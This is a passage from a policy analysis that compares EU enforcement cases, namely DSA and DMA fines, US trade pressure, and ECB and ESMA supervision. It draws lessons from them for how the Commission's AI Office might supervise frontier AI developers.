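| Company | Law | Case opened | Fine imposed | Amount | Approximate duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | €500 million | 13 months |
| Meta | DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | €200 million | 13 months |
| X | DSA | December 2023 | December 2025 | €120 million | 24 months |
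| Temu | DSA | October 2024 | May 2026 | €200 million | 19 months |
| AliExpress | DSA | March 2024 | July 2026 | €550 million | 28 months |
| Google | DMA | March 2024 | July 2026 | €890 million | 28 months |

The average of about 21 months covers only cases that ended in a fine, so it understates how long enforcement can take. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission had opened more than a dozen DSA proceedings and issued preliminary findings of a breach 20 times, but had fined only three companies. It closed one case against Meta in late November after the company made commitments. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reported that in another case, about scam advertisements, the Commission issued preliminary findings on 3 December, more than two and a half years after opening the investigation.

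The Temu decision is the closest precedent for supervising frontier developers, because it concerned the quality of a company's own risk assessment. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how an independent organisation bought products from the site for the Commission. Many of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys were dangerous. The Commission concluded that Temu had underestimated these risks and lacked solid evidence for its assessment.

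X argued that it needed more guidelines before the Commission could enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), but the Commission rejected this, according to *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026). The Commission could use similar reasoning against an AI developer that judged its model safe after weak tests, without first needing a committee to define an adequate assessment.

The X decision also covered a frontier developer's corporate group. The Commission addressed it to X.AI Holdings, two other companies, and Elon Musk personally because it treated them as a single economic unit (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

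### American pressure over digital fines

The US government has treated these laws as trade barriers since Trump returned to office in January 2025. In August 2025 he threatened countries that regulated or taxed digital services with tariffs and restrictions on chip exports. After the EU fined X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

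The Google fine drew the most direct US threat. On 23 July 2026, the day of the decision, the US Trade Representative said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The next day, Trump said he would "immediately initiate" an investigation under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against foreign practices Washington considers discriminatory (Geo News, *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*, 2026).

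Four months later the investigation had apparently not begun. On 28 November, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a column supporting the investigation, was still calling for it to formally start. The delay suggests that such threats don't always lead to retaliation, but they can still affect a regulator that can't know which ones Washington will carry out.

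National leaders mostly defended the EU's right to enforce its laws. In August 2025, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called European digital rules "an expression of European sovereignty" and said Europe would not accept threats, according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*. French President Emmanuel Macron said sanctions over digital rules would amount to coercion and require a European response. In January 2026, he urged the Commission to stand firm on both laws, according to Table.Media's *DMA* (2026).

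They were less united about how the Commission should use its powers. At the August meeting where Merz and Macron defended the rules, their governments also agreed to help "evaluate" and "update" the DMA. In *Making Enforcement Negotiable*, Küsters (2026) cites reports that Germany wanted milder enforcement, and finds this understandable because German manufacturers export heavily to the United States and rely on American cloud services. France is usually keener on strict digital regulation, but its aerospace, farming and luxury goods companies also fear tariffs.

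Some governments have a financial interest in confronting large technology companies. Fines go into the EU budget and can reduce national contributions. According to Townhall, France's Europe minister described a large Google fine as "a new revenue stream". In November 2026, France, Denmark, Spain and Italy also supported an EU-wide digital levy despite a warning from Washington, LB.ua reported, citing Politico. These governments seem prepared to risk American anger when their own budgets benefit. Fining a company for a frontier safety breach would also raise money, but blocking its model would not.

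It is harder to establish whether the Commission itself held back. Küsters compared DMA documents from before and after Trump's inauguration and found that formal enforcement decisions fell 37%, from 1.34 to 0.85 a month. That is about 14 decisions in the 10.5 months before and 14 in the 16.5 months after. The numbers are small, the database is selective, and a new law may produce more decisions in its first year than later. Küsters acknowledges that the figures are consistent with political interference but don't prove it.

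Küsters cites reports that the Commission had prepared a substantial fine against Google but that the commissioners intervened after American diplomatic pressure. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* reports that an unnamed European official told the Financial Times in September 2026 that the EU avoided unnecessary provocations over technology. In the same report, the Commission's top competition official denied that geopolitical pressure had stopped the Commission from opening investigations into American companies. Kirkwood's *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (2026) reports that officials also denied that trade tensions had affected the timing of the Google fine.

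American pressure probably affected when and how the Commission acted more than whether it acted. The Commission fined Apple and Meta while negotiating over tariffs, and fined Google a month after the EU ratified the trade deal. But it announced the X fine in a press release on a Friday, with no appearance by its president, and did not publish the decision. After the US House of Representatives released the decision in January 2026, Alaphilippe and his colleagues asked the Commission why it still hadn't published it. One reason the Commission gave was that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate.

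The Commission has a conflict of interest that a vote of member states would not remove. It enforces digital law and also negotiates trade deals for the EU, so an official who wants to fine an American company may have a colleague trying to prevent tariffs. The AI Office has the same conflict.

### Banks and financial markets

The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the euro area's largest banks directly since November 2014. Governments gave it this power unanimously in 2013, after the debt crisis showed that national supervisors could be too lenient with their own banks and that other countries might pay for the losses. Majone's argument about credible commitment fits this case well.

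The ECB can inspect a bank, make it hold more capital, remove its managers and withdraw its licence. It supervises more than 100 banks, which hold over 80% of the euro area's banking assets. The banks fund this supervision through fees of more than €600 million a year, so a government can't weaken it by withholding money. National supervisors still do much of the work through staff who join the ECB's teams for each bank.

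The ECB's supervisory board drafts its decisions on bank supervision. Most of the board's members come from national supervisors, but the law requires them to act in the interest of the EU as a whole. A draft takes effect unless the ECB's Governing Council objects within ten working days. This is a form of tacit acceptance, but by central bankers rather than ministers.

Governments have still influenced the outcome of regulators' decisions. In June 2017 the ECB declared two banks in the Veneto region to be failing, but it could not decide who would pay. Italy wound the banks up under national law and committed up to about €17 billion, mostly in guarantees, to limit the damage.

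In March 2025 the ECB cleared the Italian bank UniCredit's plan to buy a smaller rival, Banco BPM. Citing national security, Italy then used a law protecting strategic companies to impose conditions on the purchase, including that UniCredit withdraw almost completely from Russia. UniCredit dropped its bid in July. A government could similarly claim that national security justified keeping a frontier AI model in use after the Commission had restricted it, though EU courts might reject the claim.

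The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has had a much narrower role since it opened in 2011. It directly supervises credit rating agencies and a few other kinds of financial company, while national regulators supervise most of the market. It has fined the rating agencies Fitch (€5.1 million in 2019) and Moody's (€3.7 million in 2021). Both are largely American, but such small fines caused no trade dispute.

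Governments have been reluctant to give ESMA more power, even though the 2014 judgment that upheld its short-selling powers made a stronger agency legally easier to create. In 2017 the Commission proposed that ESMA supervise some investment funds and company prospectuses, but the law that governments and the Parliament agreed in 2019 left these out. The Commission tried again in December 2025 with a proposal covering major trading venues and crypto companies.

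The AI Office's powers over developers resemble the European Central Bank's (ECB) powers over banks, but it has none of the ECB's financial independence. Küsters proposes giving enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to a new authority with a protected budget and a fixed-term mandate like the ECB's. He also warns that the AI Office has the same weakness as the Commission's DMA enforcers.

### How far these cases apply to frontier AI

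| Case | What the EU body could do | What governments or national authorities did | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glyphosate | Renew approval after two deadlocks | Large countries abstained | Renewal for ten years, then lawsuits |
| GM crops | Approve cultivation after deadlocks | Opposed approvals, then won national opt-outs | Approval lost most of its effect |
| Data protection | Settle disputes between national authorities | Lead authorities were slow and others objected | Larger fines, long delays and a late reform |
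| DSA and DMA | Investigate and fine directly | Defended the rules but disagreed about how firmly to apply them | Six companies fined under American pressure |
| ECB | Supervise large banks directly | Supplied staff and sometimes used other national powers | Strong supervision with some political limits |
| ESMA | Supervise a few kinds of financial company | Resisted wider powers | Small fines and a narrow role |

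Regulators in older fields have a clearer idea of what to measure. When the Commission renewed its approval of glyphosate, it could rely on two comprehensive assessments since 2012, and banks have reported similar financial data for decades. But the EU had no agreed method for judging glyphosate's indirect effects on biodiversity, so the Commission let member states apply their own. The Commission could not easily do the same where there are no agreed methods for testing frontier AI, because it alone supervises the models.

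The bank and pesticide cases are less useful for predicting the pressure the Commission will face over OpenAI or Anthropic, because the ECB mostly supervises European banks and Bayer, which sells glyphosate, is German. The DMA is a much better guide, since six of the seven companies under its special rules are American. The pressure could well be stronger for AI, because the US government sees frontier models as a strategic asset as well as a source of revenue.

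Even the DMA and the DSA are limited comparisons, because their investigations can take too long for frontier AI. Temu complained that its fine concerned a 2024 risk assessment and did not reflect its current systems. A company selling phone chargers can still learn from a decision that arrives two years late, but a frontier developer might have replaced its model several times by then. Early requests for information or interim measures would therefore do more to prevent harm than fines after long investigations.

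These cases offer the least guidance on security. Regulators can assess a bank's capital or test a baby toy without information from intelligence services. For frontier models, the Commission may depend on intelligence that governments can quietly withhold.
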